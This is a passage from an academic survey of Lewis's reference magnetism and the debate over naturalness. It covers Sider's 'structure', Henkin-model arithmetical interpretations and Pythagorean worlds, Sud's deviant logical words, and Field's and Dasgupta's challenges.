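Theodore Sider's solution, in his 2011 book *Writing the Book of the World*, is to extend naturalness to words of every grammatical category, a broader notion he calls "structure". On his view, there are facts about which quantifiers and connectives match the structure of the world, just as there are facts about which predicates do. Definitions would then be written in "Ontologese", a language in which every expression stands for something perfectly natural.

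Williams (2007), in *Comments on Ted Sider's "Which questions are substantive?"*, gives a reason to want this extension. One might think that the quantifier "there is" is natural but the predicate "exists" is not, because everything exists and so the predicate doesn't distinguish between things. Lewis's original notion could rank only the predicate, not the quantifier. Williams also shows that the extension is hard to formulate. If naturalness is a property that anything can have, including naturalness itself, it threatens to produce a version of Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Sider avoids talk of properties by treating "natural" as an operator on sentences with gaps, as in "N(x is red)". But Williams found no good way to say in this notation that Ted has some natural property, because any variable inside the operator counts as a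 gap. Dorr and Hawthorne add that it is unclear which expressions the operator can combine with, and whether it makes sense to ask if a comma is natural.

A better notation might remove these problems, but we would still have to decide which logical words to admit. "All" and "some" can each be defined using the other and "not", and so can "and" and "or". If Sider admits only one word from each pair, he has to say that it matches the world's structure better than the other, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could support this. If he admits both, definitions get shorter, but he still needs a reason to exclude "not both" or the contrived connective with twenty-five places. Physicists can investigate whether charge is fundamental, but we have no comparable way to find out whether "and" is.

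### Does "cat" have a definition?

Even once the predicates and logical words are settled, Lewis's measure applies only to properties that have a definition. Sider gives a toy definition of hydrogen, which in words is "there exist an electron and a proton, the first of which orbits the second". Drobňák suggests we could define a water molecule by using this definition twice and adding one for oxygen. He thinks a definition of "animal" would consist of descriptions of all the atoms and molecules that make up animals.

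A definition of "cat" that listed arrangements of atoms would be extremely long. A cat weighing four kilograms contains about 4 × 10²⁶ atoms, and the definition has to cover every possible cat. If each atom could be in either of two slightly different places without affecting whether the animal was a cat, there would be 2 to the power of 4 × 10²⁶ arrangements to list. If positions vary continuously, the list is infinite.

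Lewis held that the perfectly natural properties are together enough to describe the world completely, but this does not guarantee anything better than the list. If he is right, then whenever one thing is a cat and another is not, they or their surroundings differ in perfectly natural terms, so the cats correspond to some class of physical arrangements. But that class may have no finite formula that describes it, and most classes have none. If the language has a finite stock of symbols, we can number all its finite formulas, and Cantor's argument shows that formulas that can be numbered cannot describe every class of infinitely many possible things.

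Cats may still be an exception, because a definition can proceed in stages. We might define molecules in terms of atoms, cells in terms of molecules, organisms in terms of cells, and a species as a branch of organisms related by descent. Each stage could be finite, and this is presumably what Lewis meant by a chain of definitions. One remaining difficulty is that, without names, the definition has to pick out the right branch by describing its members or ancestors. Another is that a formula draws an exact boundary, whereas "cat" has borderline cases, such as the early ancestors of cats. At best, there will be many finite definitions that differ slightly about where cats begin. According to Drobňák, Sider doubts that there is any effective way to define properties like being an animal but believes that the definitions exist in theory. This seems plausible for cats, because human brains and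 trained image classifiers are finite physical systems that sort cats from other things fairly reliably, so some finite physical description must come close.

Lewis needs these definitions to be finite for everything people talk about, including cats, shoes and mortgages. Williams's n + 1 argument against shuffled interpretations fails if n is infinite, because adding 1 then makes no difference. A single word with no finite definition would also make the total length for the ordinary interpretation infinite. Any interpretation, however perverse, would then score better if it gave every word a finitely definable meaning.

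### Starting higher up

The definitions would be shorter if they started from a richer set of basic properties. Lewis wanted perfectly natural properties to account for similarity, causation and laws, and all three appear in geology and biology as well as in particle physics. Jonathan Schaffer has therefore argued that the special sciences, meaning those other than fundamental physics, also discover perfectly natural properties. If he is right, the definition of "cat" might be very short.

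Williams doubts that this goes far enough, since no science studies shoes as such, and it is unclear how we would define "shoe", everyday verbs or words like "cruel" in the vocabulary of biology and geology. There are also metaphysical problems. Followers of Lewis expect perfectly natural properties to vary independently, but it seems impossible for exact physical duplicates to differ chemically. And if biological kinds are perfectly natural and have vague boundaries, the world itself may be vague, not just our words.

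Drobňák's argument about the social sciences suggests moving further still from the vocabulary of physics. Even if "interest rate on a mortgage" has a finite definition in terms of mass, charge and spin, he sees no reason why the length of that definition should affect how good a theory of the housing market is. He thinks social scientists might do better to measure simplicity in psychological or behavioural terms. A theory of what people's words mean is also a theory about human behaviour, so his argument seems to apply to it as well. A richer vocabulary makes definitions shorter, but Lewis's project was to explain meaning in terms of more basic facts. If the vocabulary treats belief and desire as basic, that explanation is incomplete, and if it treats reference as basic too, there is nothing left to explain.

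### Ranking without definitions

We could also give up definitions and treat "more natural than" as basic. Williams points out that the most convincing examples were already comparisons. Green seems more natural than grue, and biological kinds more natural than kinds of artefact, and we didn't reach these judgments by counting the symbols in definitions. This approach does not require "cat" to have a physical definition. It also does not require a bottom level of perfectly natural properties, since there could be more and more natural ones without end.

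Rankings of single words do not easily give us a ranking of whole interpretations. Williams's three interpretations of "rock", "tree" and "human" formed a cycle when we compared them word by word. We broke the cycle by comparing lengths, which are no longer available.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not specific to majority voting. Suppose that we want a rule for combining several rankings of three or more options into a single ranking. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can satisfy four conditions, given here with words in place of voters:

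- The rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of word-by-word rankings.
- If A assigns a more natural meaning than B to every word, A ranks above B.
- Whether A ranks above B depends only on how A and B compare on each word, and not on any third interpretation.
- No single word always decides the result.

Williams found the second and fourth conditions plausible for eligibility but was unsure about the other two, so he left open whether the theorem causes the trouble that Hansen and Morreau later saw in it. A defender could avoid that trouble by supposing that naturalness comes in degrees that we can add. Lengths explained why addition made sense, but without them the defender has to accept the whole scale of degrees as a basic fact about the world.

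### English as the canonical language

Finally, the canonical language could be one we already speak. Semantics textbooks are written in English with some technical vocabulary, not in the language of particle physics. In English, the meanings of "shoe", "string" and "cat" can each be defined in one word. Williams discusses this option mainly to show what a good canonical language should do, and he finds several problems with it.

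English already contains the words "refers" and "true", so a theory of reference that used its whole vocabulary would presuppose what it was meant to explain. It would also make worse predictions. Suppose that French speakers apply "vert" to a range of colours slightly closer to blue than the range English speakers call "green". "Vert" should then have a slightly different extension from "green", but the theory would favour greenness as its meaning because greenness, unlike the French colour, has a one-word definition in English. Creatures in a distant world full of things we have no words for could presumably still talk about their surroundings, yet all their meanings would have poor scores. The word "that" could also make the scores trivial, because if an English speaker can use it to pick out a shuffled variant of green, the variant has a one-word definition too.

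Refinements might deal with some of these problems, but the choice of English would remain arbitrary. Speakers of a language with "grue" and "bleen" as simple words could take their own language as canonical and conclude that our word "green" means grue. Williams thinks that whether this arbitrariness matters depends on whether reference explains anything. If what words refer to helps explain, for example, why people succeed in what they do, then a theory that bases reference on an arbitrary list of English words can't be right. If reference explains nothing, he sees no objection yet to such a theory. On an intermediate view, the truth conditions of whole sentences explain something, but the reference of single words matters only because it helps determine those truth conditions. Someone who holds this view could give a substantial account of truth conditions, based on conventions, and let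 an arbitrarily chosen vocabulary settle whatever that account leaves open about reference.

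## When the shortest interpretation is about numbers

The n + 1 argument favours ordinary meanings because we describe a shuffled interpretation by starting from the ordinary one and adding something. It would not apply to a deviant interpretation built from scratch. Williams found a way to build such an interpretation in a 1949 proof by the logician Leon Henkin. Henkin proved that every consistent theory has a model, a result that Putnam's model-theoretic argument assumes, and the proof also shows how to construct the model.

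### A model made of names

Williams illustrates the recipe with a theory that has one predicate, "dog", and two sentences, "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog".

1. Add witnesses. For each sentence of the form "something is so-and-so", introduce a name for such a thing. The theory gains "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog".
2. Complete the theory. For every sentence of the enlarged language, add either the sentence or its negation, without ever creating a contradiction. For example, the theory leaves open whether there is anything besides Fido and Betsy, so we can add that there is not. If we add that there is, the extra thing needs a witness too, and a richer theory may need infinitely many rounds of these two steps.
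3. Build the model. Use the names themselves as the objects, so that "Fido" refers to the word "Fido" and "Betsy" to the word "Betsy". Let "dog" apply to a name exactly when the completed theory contains the sentence that consists of that name followed by "is a dog". It therefore applies to "Fido" and not to "Betsy". (If the theory contains an identity, such as "Cicero is Tully", the two names together count as one object.)
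4. Replace the objects. Put the number 0 in place of the word "Fido" and the number 1 in place of "Betsy". "Dog" now applies to 0 and not to 1.

Both of the original sentences are true in this model, because 0 is a "dog" and 1 is not. We no longer need the names "Fido" and "Betsy", so we can drop them from the language.

The first two steps ensure that sentences about everything get the right truth values in larger theories. Suppose a predicate F applies to every object in the model, but the theory does not contain "everything is F". Since the theory is complete, it contains "something is not F", so it also contains a witness, "N is not F", for some name N. But then F does not apply to N, which contradicts the supposition.

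The last step works with any objects, such as the atoms and fish Williams mentions, provided there are the right number of them. An interpreter can even decide in advance which object each name will stand for, as long as this agrees with the identities in the theory, so "London" could stand for 17.

This recipe doesn't require knowing what "dog" ordinarily means, and it works even for theories that arguably have no ordinary interpretation. Williams's example is arithmetic with the negation of its Gödel sentence added. The axioms neither prove nor refute the Gödel sentence, so the enlarged theory is consistent, but it is false of the ordinary numbers because the Gödel sentence is true of them. We therefore have no reason to expect the description of a Henkin model to be an ordinary description with something added, and no reason yet to expect it to be shorter than the ordinary one. Williams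 thinks this stand-off is already bad for Lewis, who wanted the ordinary interpretation to count as correct.

### The cost of a list

Williams takes the total theory to be the sum of everyday platitudes, and assumes that it is consistent and could be true in a world with finitely many things. He adds the sentence "there are exactly n things", for some suitable n, and uses Henkin's recipe to make a model whose objects are the numbers from 0 to n − 1. On this arithmetical interpretation, every platitude is true. "London is a city", for instance, might be true because 17 belongs to a certain class of numbers.

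These classes will mostly be miscellaneous, so one would expect them to score badly. But they are finite, and we can define a finite class by listing its members:

x is a city if and only if x = 3 **or** x = 17 **or** x = 204 ...

If numerals don't count toward the length of a definition, a list of k numbers has a length of k − 1 connectives. Let m be the total number of connectives in the lists for the whole vocabulary. The arithmetical interpretation may be much shorter than m, because some classes have shorter definitions than a list. For example, an interpreter might apply "is a person" to all the numbers below eight billion, which takes one inequality instead of eight billion clauses.

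The number m doesn't depend on physics, but the length of the ordinary interpretation does, because on Lewis's measure a definition of "person" must be stated in terms of the deepest physical level. A world could be just like ours from the quarks up, except that the particles in the role of quarks consist of smaller ones, subquarks. Definitions there would have to describe arrangements of subquarks. Another world could have a further layer below that, and so on without end.

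As an invented example, suppose a language has 50 predicates and the model has 1,000 objects. The lists then require at most about 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 connectives. Suppose also that the ordinary interpretation requires 10,000 connectives in our world and that each extra layer doubles that number.

| Layers below the quarks | Cost of the ordinary interpretation | Greatest cost of the arithmetical interpretation |
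|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 50,000 |

With three extra layers, the arithmetical interpretation is shorter. Realistic lists would be far longer. Even in this small model, a relation such as "is taller than" might need a list of hundreds of thousands of pairs. But longer lists only increase the number of layers needed. Even if they were a trillion times as long, 43 layers would be enough.

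A defender of Lewis might object that the score depends on the shortest definition, and that we have only seen the obvious definition get longer. This objection fails because a finite basic vocabulary allows only finitely many different definitions with fewer than m connectives, while subquarks might make up quarks in infinitely many ways. Some of these ways must therefore take at least m connectives to define. Measuring length by Kolmogorov complexity would slow the growth if each layer repeated the pattern of the one above, since a short program could apply the same rule repeatedly, but it would not help if the layers followed no pattern.

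### Pythagorean worlds

Williams calls a world Pythagorean if it matches ours at the everyday level but the arithmetical interpretation beats the ordinary one. People there behave as we do and accept the same platitudes, so both interpretations fit perfectly, and the arithmetical one wins because it is shorter. The ordinary interpretation would therefore be wrong, though Williams does not claim that the arithmetical one would be the best, because some other deviant interpretation might be shorter still.

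This differs in kind from the failure in the permutation argument, which left no fact about what "London" names. In a Pythagorean world, "London" definitely does not name London. If the arithmetical interpretation is best, the word names a number, though perhaps no particular number, because swapping two numerals throughout the lists leaves their length unchanged.

The argument also covers richer languages. Henkin extended his theorem in 1950 to languages that can talk about properties as well as objects. If the platitudes include claims about what is possible, the model must also include other "worlds" made of numbers. The lists stay finite if there are finitely many of these worlds and the platitudes do not require that there could have been more than some finite number of things.

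Williams raises three problems for Lewis's theory. One is that meaning would depend on facts that should not affect it in this way. Philosophers already accept that hidden structure can affect reference. In Putnam's Twin Earth example, people on a distant planet use "water" to refer to the liquid in their lakes, which seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. In a Pythagorean world, however, Lewis's theory implies that structure far below the quarks would make "water" refer to a class of numbers rather than the liquid in lakes.

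Another problem is that the actual world might be Pythagorean. Both m and the length of the ordinary definitions are enormous, and Williams sees no reason to think that m is larger. If m is smaller, Lewis's theory implies that our own words do not refer to the things around us. Williams would regard that as a refutation of the theory.

The remaining problem is that even if the actual world is not Pythagorean, we have no way to know this. In worlds with enough layers, the ordinary interpretation is longer than the one about numbers, and for all we know, a world whose deepest layer is quarks has enough. Schaffer has also argued that we have no reason to think there is a deepest layer. Williams had rejected radical indeterminacy partly to preserve our knowledge of what words mean, and Lewis's solution threatens that knowledge.

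A defender of Lewis might argue that since we know "London" names London, the ordinary definitions must be short enough if Lewis is right. But this would let philosophers conclude, without doing any experiments, that matter does not have too many layers, which seems to be a question for physicists.

### Must the rivals share a vocabulary?

Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, replies that the argument confuses fit with length. The arithmetical interpretation makes the platitudes true whatever lies below the quarks, so its fit does not depend on microphysics, but its length still might. If we cannot define the interpretation in physical terms, it has no degree of naturalness on Lewis's measure, and Drobňák thinks it is not a candidate at all. He compares it to a theory of consciousness that appeals to a divine spark, which neuroscientists would not rank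 alongside theories they can test.

He supports this by saying that the primary function of language is to represent the world around us. But people also talk about numbers. If numbers had no physical definition, a rule requiring every interpretation to have one would exclude the correct interpretation of "27 is odd".

In a footnote, Williams had assumed that mathematical vocabulary is perfectly natural, or at least has a finite definition in perfectly natural terms that is the same in every world. Drobňák objects that the lengths of the arithmetical and ordinary interpretations are then in different units. Suppose the arithmetical interpretation takes 2,000 connectives in mathematical terms and the ordinary one takes 2,500 in physical terms. He thinks calling the first shorter would be like comparing a high jump in centimetres with another in inches, except that nobody has a rule for converting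 the units. He concludes that all rival interpretations must be defined in the same basic terms.

As evidence that Lewis would have agreed, Drobňák cites Lewis's remark that his definition of perfect duplicates does not apply between worlds with different physics. But the two interpretations are rivals within a single world. If the canonical language has both physical and mathematical predicates, both definitions belong to the same language, and their lengths can be compared directly. Physicists use numbers to state laws about mass and charge, so a language for stating those laws may need both kinds of predicate.

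Drobňák also considers the possibility that numbers do have physical definitions. He suggests defining them by their role in a theory whose other terms already have meanings, as the detective does with "Jack the Ripper". The definition of a number would then contain the physical definitions of many other terms. Every meaning on the arithmetical interpretation would need a definition like this, but only some ordinary meanings would, such as being stressed, which we might define in terms of adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol. He therefore expects the arithmetical interpretation to be longer.

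If Drobňák is right about how to define numbers, their definitions would also grow with each layer below the quarks. The length of the arithmetical interpretation would then no longer be fixed, which would block the argument. But he admits it is strange to require microphysical descriptions of numbers, and he doubts that existing attempts to do without abstract objects could provide them.

The argument does not depend on numbers, because Henkin's recipe works equally well with places. Lewis counted spatial relations as basic, and they could stay basic however many layers there were below the quarks. An interpreter could list places by their distances from some landmark. The list would be the same length in every world if the description of the landmark did not mention particular kinds of particle. This interpretation would use the same basic terms as the ordinary one, so requiring a shared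 vocabulary would not exclude it.

### Infinite theories and missing quarks

Timothy Bays, who commented on the argument at a workshop, pointed out a tension in it. The platitudes must not require infinitely many things, but the model consists of numbers, of which there are infinitely many. If people accept arithmetic, no finite model makes their total theory true, so the lists would never end, and if they reject it, they have no numbers to put in the model. Williams concedes that the argument may therefore be unable to persuade people about their own language. He replies that we can still apply it to a community with no opinion about numbers, and that Lewis's theory should give the right results for that community's language too.

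The restriction to finite models may not be essential. In another footnote, Williams mentions a result by Paul Bernays that shows how to express Henkin's construction in the language of arithmetic. If the platitudes form a finite list, an arithmetical definition could consist of the platitudes in numerical code and a fixed set of instructions for completing them and reading off the extensions. This definition would be finite even if the model were infinite, and it would contain no physics.

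The result also makes it harder to dismiss the idea that the actual world is Pythagorean. If we measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, the arithmetical interpretation is only slightly longer than the platitudes themselves. To be shorter, the ordinary interpretation would have to define everything we talk about in terms of particles, in roughly the space it takes to write down the platitudes.

John Hawthorne, the other commentator, asked whether a world with subquarks could contain quarks at all. Suppose that being a quark is perfectly natural in our world, and that a property perfectly natural in one world is perfectly natural in every world. If the deeper world contained quarks, definitions there could stop at quarks and would be no longer than ours. Williams avoids this by supposing that the deeper world contains no quarks, only particles that play their part but have different properties.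 Strictly speaking, the properties that play the part of being human then become less natural from world to world, while being human itself does not. The people in those worlds, or their counterparts, still have names for one another that do not refer to those people.

### More facts to fit

The arithmetical interpretation fits because global descriptivism requires only that sentences be true. Lewis's own account, which is based on conventions, also requires them to be true in the right situations. "London is a city" is true in some possible situations and false in others, whereas 17 belongs to a fixed list of numbers in every situation or in none. The extension of "city" would therefore have to vary, so that it contained 17 only in situations where London is a city. The obvious way to describe this variation mentions London and cities, which makes the interpretation longer than the ordinary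 one, as in the n + 1 argument. Any other description would have to distinguish the same situations in physical terms, so extra layers below the quarks would probably lengthen it too.

This reply seems to me more promising than a ban on numbers, although Williams says only that it is not obvious whether Lewis's account avoids the problem.

Conventions depend on what people believe, so the reply requires that something has already settled the content of their beliefs. Global descriptivism does not require this. Williams notes that it could even apply to a language of thought, an inner code in which the brain stores beliefs. But the arithmetical interpretation would then be a rival interpretation of that language too.

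Williams later considered a still stricter notion of fit. Suppose that people have a convention of accepting "that square is red" only when they have a belief with a particular square and redness as its parts. An interpretation that assigns numbers to these words would then fit badly. This leaves even more of the problem to a theory of thought, where Williams thinks it may be easier to solve. Nothing about the name "Aristotle" suits it to stand for Aristotle, whereas it seems to be no coincidence that squarish perceptions represent squares. Chalmers likewise holds that a theory that starts from such basic forms of representation can exclude permuted interpretations without a further principle about what it is reasonable to believe. It is unclear how far this approach extends, since nobody perceives electrons, and beliefs may not have parts that correspond to tenses or adverbs.

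If conventions settle only the truth conditions of sentences, they leave some choice about what individual words mean. Schwarz asks in *Lewis on magnetism* why anyone would want those meanings to be natural rather than, say, easy for linguists to work with.

Magnetists could instead keep global descriptivism and accept perfectly natural properties above the level of physics. Definitions that started from biology would not get longer if physicists found another layer below the quarks. Williams regards this as a remedy, but finds it embarrassing that a local problem about meaning should require such a large metaphysical commitment. The remedy also doesn't show that the ordinary interpretation is shorter than m, only that it would stop getting longer.

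### Deviant logical words

The arithmetical interpretation changes the meanings of ordinary names and predicates. Sud constructs deviant interpretations that keep the meanings of the names and of all or nearly all the predicates, but change the meanings of the logical words. These are a problem for magnetists who think that only the meanings of predicates can be more or less natural.

A simple case, which Sud credits to Williams, uses the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. Every predicate, including "real number", keeps its ordinary meaning, so a score that counts only predicates stays the same. But "everything" ranges over only a countable selection of things, chosen so that all sentences keep their truth conditions. Sud leaves open whether magnetists could object that the selection itself involves an unnatural property.

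Sud's first result reinterprets "something" without restricting what it ranges over. He treats the word as a rule that takes a property and gives a proposition. Given the property of being a dog, the rule gives the proposition that there is a dog. He then supposes that our language cannot express some proposition p, which he finds very plausible. English without "knows" and related words presumably could not express the proposition that Williamson knows that grass is green, and some possible language should be richer than actual English in the same way.

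If p is inexpressible, so is the property of being such that p, because a predicate for it would yield a sentence for p. Sud changes the rule for "something" only for this property, so that "something" applied to it gives the proposition that monkeys fly. No sentence combines "something" with this property, so every sentence keeps its meaning. This includes sentences too long for anyone to use, so the old and new rules would still give matching sentence meanings even if people's dispositions somehow settled what those long sentences mean.

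This change may be harmless if the meaning of a logical word is just its role in inference, which stays the same. Sud considers it arbitrary to say this about logical words but not about predicates. His second result avoids the dispute because it also changes a predicate.

Sud takes a predicate that could not apply to anything, such as "non-self-identical", and reassigns it to an "alien" property, a perfectly natural one that no actual thing has or could have had. To show that there might be such properties, he imagines people in a world without quarks. In our world, physicists call one "flavour" of quark "up". If only quarks can be up, and no non-quark could have been a quark, then nothing in that world could have been up. The people there also lack the words to express the proposition that some merely possible quark is up. Sud assumes that some property is alien to us in the same way.

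Names refer to actual things, so "London is non-self-identical" is still impossible after the change. "Something is non-self-identical" is the difficult case, because something with the alien property could have existed. Sud therefore adjusts the meaning of "something" so that the alien property counts as one that nothing could have, and makes matching changes to "not" and "or". He proves that every sentence then keeps its original meaning. On Lewis's measure, the predicate's new meaning is better than its old one, because the alien property scores 0, whereas "x is not identical to x" contains one connective. So a theory that scores only predicates would assign the predicate the wrong meaning.

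The proof covers only a predicate that could not apply to anything. Sud believes more complicated constructions would work for other predicates, but he does not give them. He also admits that his assumptions are controversial, since some philosophers deny that quarks are essentially quarks. He replies that whether our words refer should not depend on how such debates turn out.

Sud concludes that anyone who accepts natural properties because of Putnam's argument should also accept, as Sider does, that some meanings of logical words are more natural than others. Scoring the entire theory of meaning, as Williams proposed, has a similar effect if the canonical language contains the ordinary "something", because the deviant rule then needs an extra clause. But this does not help against the arithmetical interpretation, which keeps the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and changes only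 what "everything" and "something" range over. Restricting them to the numbers below n makes the interpretation slightly longer, by the same amount in every world.

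## Why naturalness should fix meaning, and what might replace it

Even if someone repaired the eligibility score so that the ordinary interpretation always came out best, we could still ask why the interpretation with the best score should be the correct one. The ancient Romans had never heard of charge or quarks, yet on Lewis's theory, what their words referred to depended partly on how long it takes to define cats and roads in those terms. Williams, who gives this example, has some sympathy with readers who find this strange. It is not obvious why being fundamental should make a property easier to refer to, especially when no speaker knows that it is fundamental.

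A blunt reply is that we judge theories by their results, so if eligibility gives plausible referents for every language we test it on, magnetism is a philosophical discovery and needs no further defence. But there are few results so far. Nobody has written out a physical definition of "cat", so the claim that eligibility favours ordinary meanings over deviant ones rests on the n + 1 argument, which does not cover interpretations about numbers.

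### A relation anyone could define

On Lewis's view, for a word to refer to something just is for a high-scoring interpretation to assign that thing to the word. Asking why reference favours natural properties would then be like asking why triangles have three sides.

But we can define other relations between words and things in the same way. Schwarz asks why the correct interpretation should not be the one with the second most natural meanings, or the least natural. "Second most natural" is as well defined as "most natural", barring ties, though there may be no least natural interpretation, since we can usually find a less natural one.

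Sider (2022) gives a more systematic version of the challenge in *Dasgupta's Detonation*. He calls grue-like counterparts of the natural properties "shmatural", and replaces "natural" with "shmatural" throughout Lewis's theory of reference to define a relation called "shmeference". Our word "green" refers to greenness and shmefers to something like grueness. Referring to natural properties is part of what reference is, just as shmeferring to shmatural ones is part of what shmeference is.

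Lewis could reply that the question was about reference, and that shmeference is a different subject. This is true, but it gives us no reason to care about reference more than shmeference.

### The simplest theory of meaning

Williams's early work on Lewis suggests a reason why naturalness should fix meaning. Interpretationists say that the right theory of meaning is the best theory of the facts of use, and simplicity is part of what makes any theory good.

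Lewis's account of laws already measures a theory's simplicity by its length when stated in perfectly natural terms. If we measure semantic theories the same way, eligibility is ordinary simplicity, and magnetism needs no separate principle. A shuffled interpretation is worse because it is needlessly complex, like a theory of the planets with a superfluous clause.

This makes magnetism less mysterious, but it is unclear whether Lewis's measure of simplicity suits any subject other than fundamental physics. Ecologists' equations for the growth of animal populations are short, but written out in terms of particles, they would be far longer than general relativity. It seems odd to conclude that ecology is the more complex theory. Williams replies that we rarely have to choose between a theory of animals and a theory of gravity. When we compare two ecological theories, both need long definitions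 of animals, so the extra length should roughly cancel out.

The reply works against shuffled interpretations, because the shuffled and ordinary meanings of "runs" both contain a definition of running. It does not help against the arithmetical interpretation, which contains no definitions of cities or people to offset the length of those in the ordinary interpretation.

Someone could also ask why simplicity should depend on natural terms. Williams borrows an answer from Sider, who thinks the aim of inquiry is to believe truths in concepts that match the structure of the world. If so, we should compare theories in the form that ideal thinkers would give them. But this answer assumes that it is better to think in natural terms, which also needs a defence.

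### Reference has to explain something

In *Writing the Book of the World*, Sider develops Williams's idea into an argument about explanation. In his example, a high-school teacher writes on the chalkboard that maiasaurs, a kind of dinosaur, were social animals that travelled in herds of as many as 10,000. According to Sider, those particular marks appeared there partly because they refer to maiasaurs and their properties.

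1. What people's words refer to helps explain what they say and do.
2. Explanations have to use reasonably natural terms. Even if someone found a contrived relation that matched share prices to the motions of the planets, it would not explain the stock market.
3. Any relation that linked people to the meanings on a bizarre interpretation would be extremely unnatural.
4. So reference does not link people to those meanings.

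To support the third step, Sider says that bizarre meanings have no simple basis in physics and no physically simple connection to human beings. He allows that if reference were a basic ingredient of the world, as charge may be, it could connect "cat" to cherries as a brute fact, but he thinks reference clearly is not basic.

Here the reference relation has to be natural, and the naturalness of the referents follows from that. The argument can therefore support theories of reference quite unlike Lewis's. Ruth Millikan, for example, holds that evolution selected the relation between our representations and the things they stand for. A sceptic could ask why it did not select a gerrymandered relation instead. Sider compares this to asking why genes rather than "gruegenes" explain inheritance. A creature's gruegenetic properties depend on the physical make-up of the nearest pair of blue jeans.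 There are so many of these properties that someone could concoct "laws" relating them to inheritance that are as precise as the real laws of genetics, but no biologist would take such laws seriously.

The argument also changes how much naturalness can do. On Lewis's score, a word can have the more natural meaning even if that makes some accepted sentences false. Sider imagines a community that uses "amulet" as we do. By chance, everything they have called an amulet is gold, apart from one silver ornament, and they have no other gold objects. Being gold is far more natural than being a small piece of jewellery that people think protects them from harm. Interpreting "amulet" as "gold" also makes nearly everything they say about amulets true, so the score seems to imply that this is what the word means, even though the silver ornament is obviously an amulet.

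We could improve the notion of fit by counting what speakers would say as well as what they do say, since these people would call other silver ornaments amulets. Sider expects similar examples to survive any such repair. In one from John Hawthorne, a physically special line happens to run through the Ural mountains, but this would not make it the exact boundary of Europe. Sider concludes that being highly natural gives a meaning no automatic advantage for everyday words, though extreme unnaturalness still rules it out. Words such as "mass" are different because physicists introduce them to name a basic quantity.

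This version of magnetism rules out shuffled interpretations and leaves close cases to other considerations. It may also be better than the score at ruling out the arithmetical interpretation, because the number 17 does not seem to explain why anyone writes "London is a city", however short its definition. Mathematical words are harder to handle because some philosophers think that only things with causal powers can explain anything. If they are right, the argument cannot show that Jones means plus rather than quus. Sider rejects that view of explanation, but says he would accept this limit on the argument if the view were correct.

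### Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate

Sider's argument works only if the reference of individual words explains something. Hartry Field raised the possibility in 1975 that only the truth conditions of whole sentences matter, and Williams applies this idea to magnetism with two imaginary theorists. Sensible Sandy measures the length of definitions in Lewis's canonical language. Crazy Cate uses a canonical language in which every basic predicate stands for the shuffled counterpart of a natural property. Shuffled meanings have short definitions in Cate's language, so her theory implies that "Ann" stands for Ben and that "runs" applies to whoever the shuffle assigns to a runner. Sandy and Cate disagree about the reference of nearly every word, but they agree about the circumstances in which each sentence is true.

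Field's original target was the causal theory of reference. Suppose we permute all events, and say that event c causes* event e if the permutation maps e's actual cause to c. We can then define reference* in terms of causation*, and reference* gives every sentence the same truth conditions as reference does. Both relations exist, so a theorist needs some justification for choosing one over the other.

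Field thought that a theory of meaning must assign reasonable truth conditions to whole sentences without taking meaning as basic. Sandy's and Cate's theories both do this. Sandy's also matches what we ordinarily call "reference", but Field regarded this as a convention, like driving on the left. So there may be no deep reason why natural properties are magnets. This does not make reference indeterminate, because it is still a plain fact that "Ann" refers to Ann, just as it is a fact that British drivers keep left, though they could have kept right.

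The chalkboard example does not refute this view. We could explain the marks by the teacher's belief that maiasaurs lived in herds and her wish to tell the class. That explanation uses the content of whole thoughts, and Sandy and Cate describe that content in the same way. Williams has argued elsewhere that reasoning depends on words keeping the same reference from one step to the next, but reference* is just as stable as reference.

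Some conventions are still better than others. A rule that drivers keep left until midday and right afterwards would coordinate traffic, but one stopped watch could cause chaos. Williams thinks Cate's theory resembles this rule. When someone says "the ball fell because it was pushed off the edge", Cate takes her to be talking about some other object and a contrived counterpart of pushing, which makes a good explanation look like a bad one. Cate also has to abandon the normal search for the simplest theory of the data. But both criticisms rely on Sandy's measure of simplicity, and in Cate's vocabulary Sandy's theory is the complicated one. Calling Sandy's convention better therefore requires an objective standard of simplicity, such as the one Williams borrowed from Sider.

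Not every part of the canonical language is a matter of convention. An interpretation on which "everything" ranges over only some things can change the truth conditions of sentences. Wanting there to be no suffering anywhere is different from wanting there to be none in some region, so we have a reason to prefer a theory on which we can want there to be none anywhere. By contrast, whether the canonical language has "and" and "not" or only "not both" plausibly makes no difference to truth conditions. Williams is willing to call that choice arbitrary, so magnetists need not look for evidence about which connective is fundamental.

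Conventionalism also makes it easier to accept English as the canonical language. Williams proposes refining English first. He would remove words such as "refers" and "believes" because they would make the theory circular. Where English draws an arbitrary line, as between green and blue, he would add words for all the similar places the line could go, so that the theory doesn't imply that French speakers mean exactly what we mean by "green". He would also remove words that rest on confusions. If rest mass turns out to be the quantity that matters in physics, refined English would have a word for it and none for the muddled older notion. The theory would then imply that earlier physicists meant rest mass, whether or not it is a perfectly natural property.

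If we measure the length of definitions in refined English, the arithmetical interpretation no longer risks coming out best, since "city" has a one-word definition and a list of numbers does not. Extra layers of matter below the quarks make no difference either. But the measure is somewhat arbitrary. Whether "spork" is a magnet depends on whether we start from the English of 1900 or that of 2000, and speakers of a fully shuffled English could use the same method to reach a shuffled theory of reference. Williams finds the first consequence harmless and accepts the second. He offers the proposal as a fallback in case no better-founded measure is available.

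### Dasgupta's challenge

A defender of Lewis will want more than a good convention, but in 2018 the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta argued that believers in natural properties cannot have it. As Sider reports the argument, these realists must hold that it is objectively better to think in natural terms than in shmatural ones. If green were a better basis for prediction than grue only because of human habits, believing in natural properties would lose its main point. But it is hard to see why a property's metaphysical status alone should make it better to think in terms of that property.

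A realist might say that scientists ought to look for laws, meaning simple generalisations in natural terms, because that is part of what "ought" means. Dasgupta can reply that "relations are cheap", since we can also define "shmought" so that scientists shmought to look for simple generalisations in shmatural terms. The realist's choice of "ought" then looks like a stipulation that others could have made differently. Sider compares the realist's move to P. F. Strawson's claim that relying on past experience is reasonable by definition. A community that expected the next raven not to be black because every raven so far had been black could define its own word "reasonable" so that this expectation counted as "reasonable".

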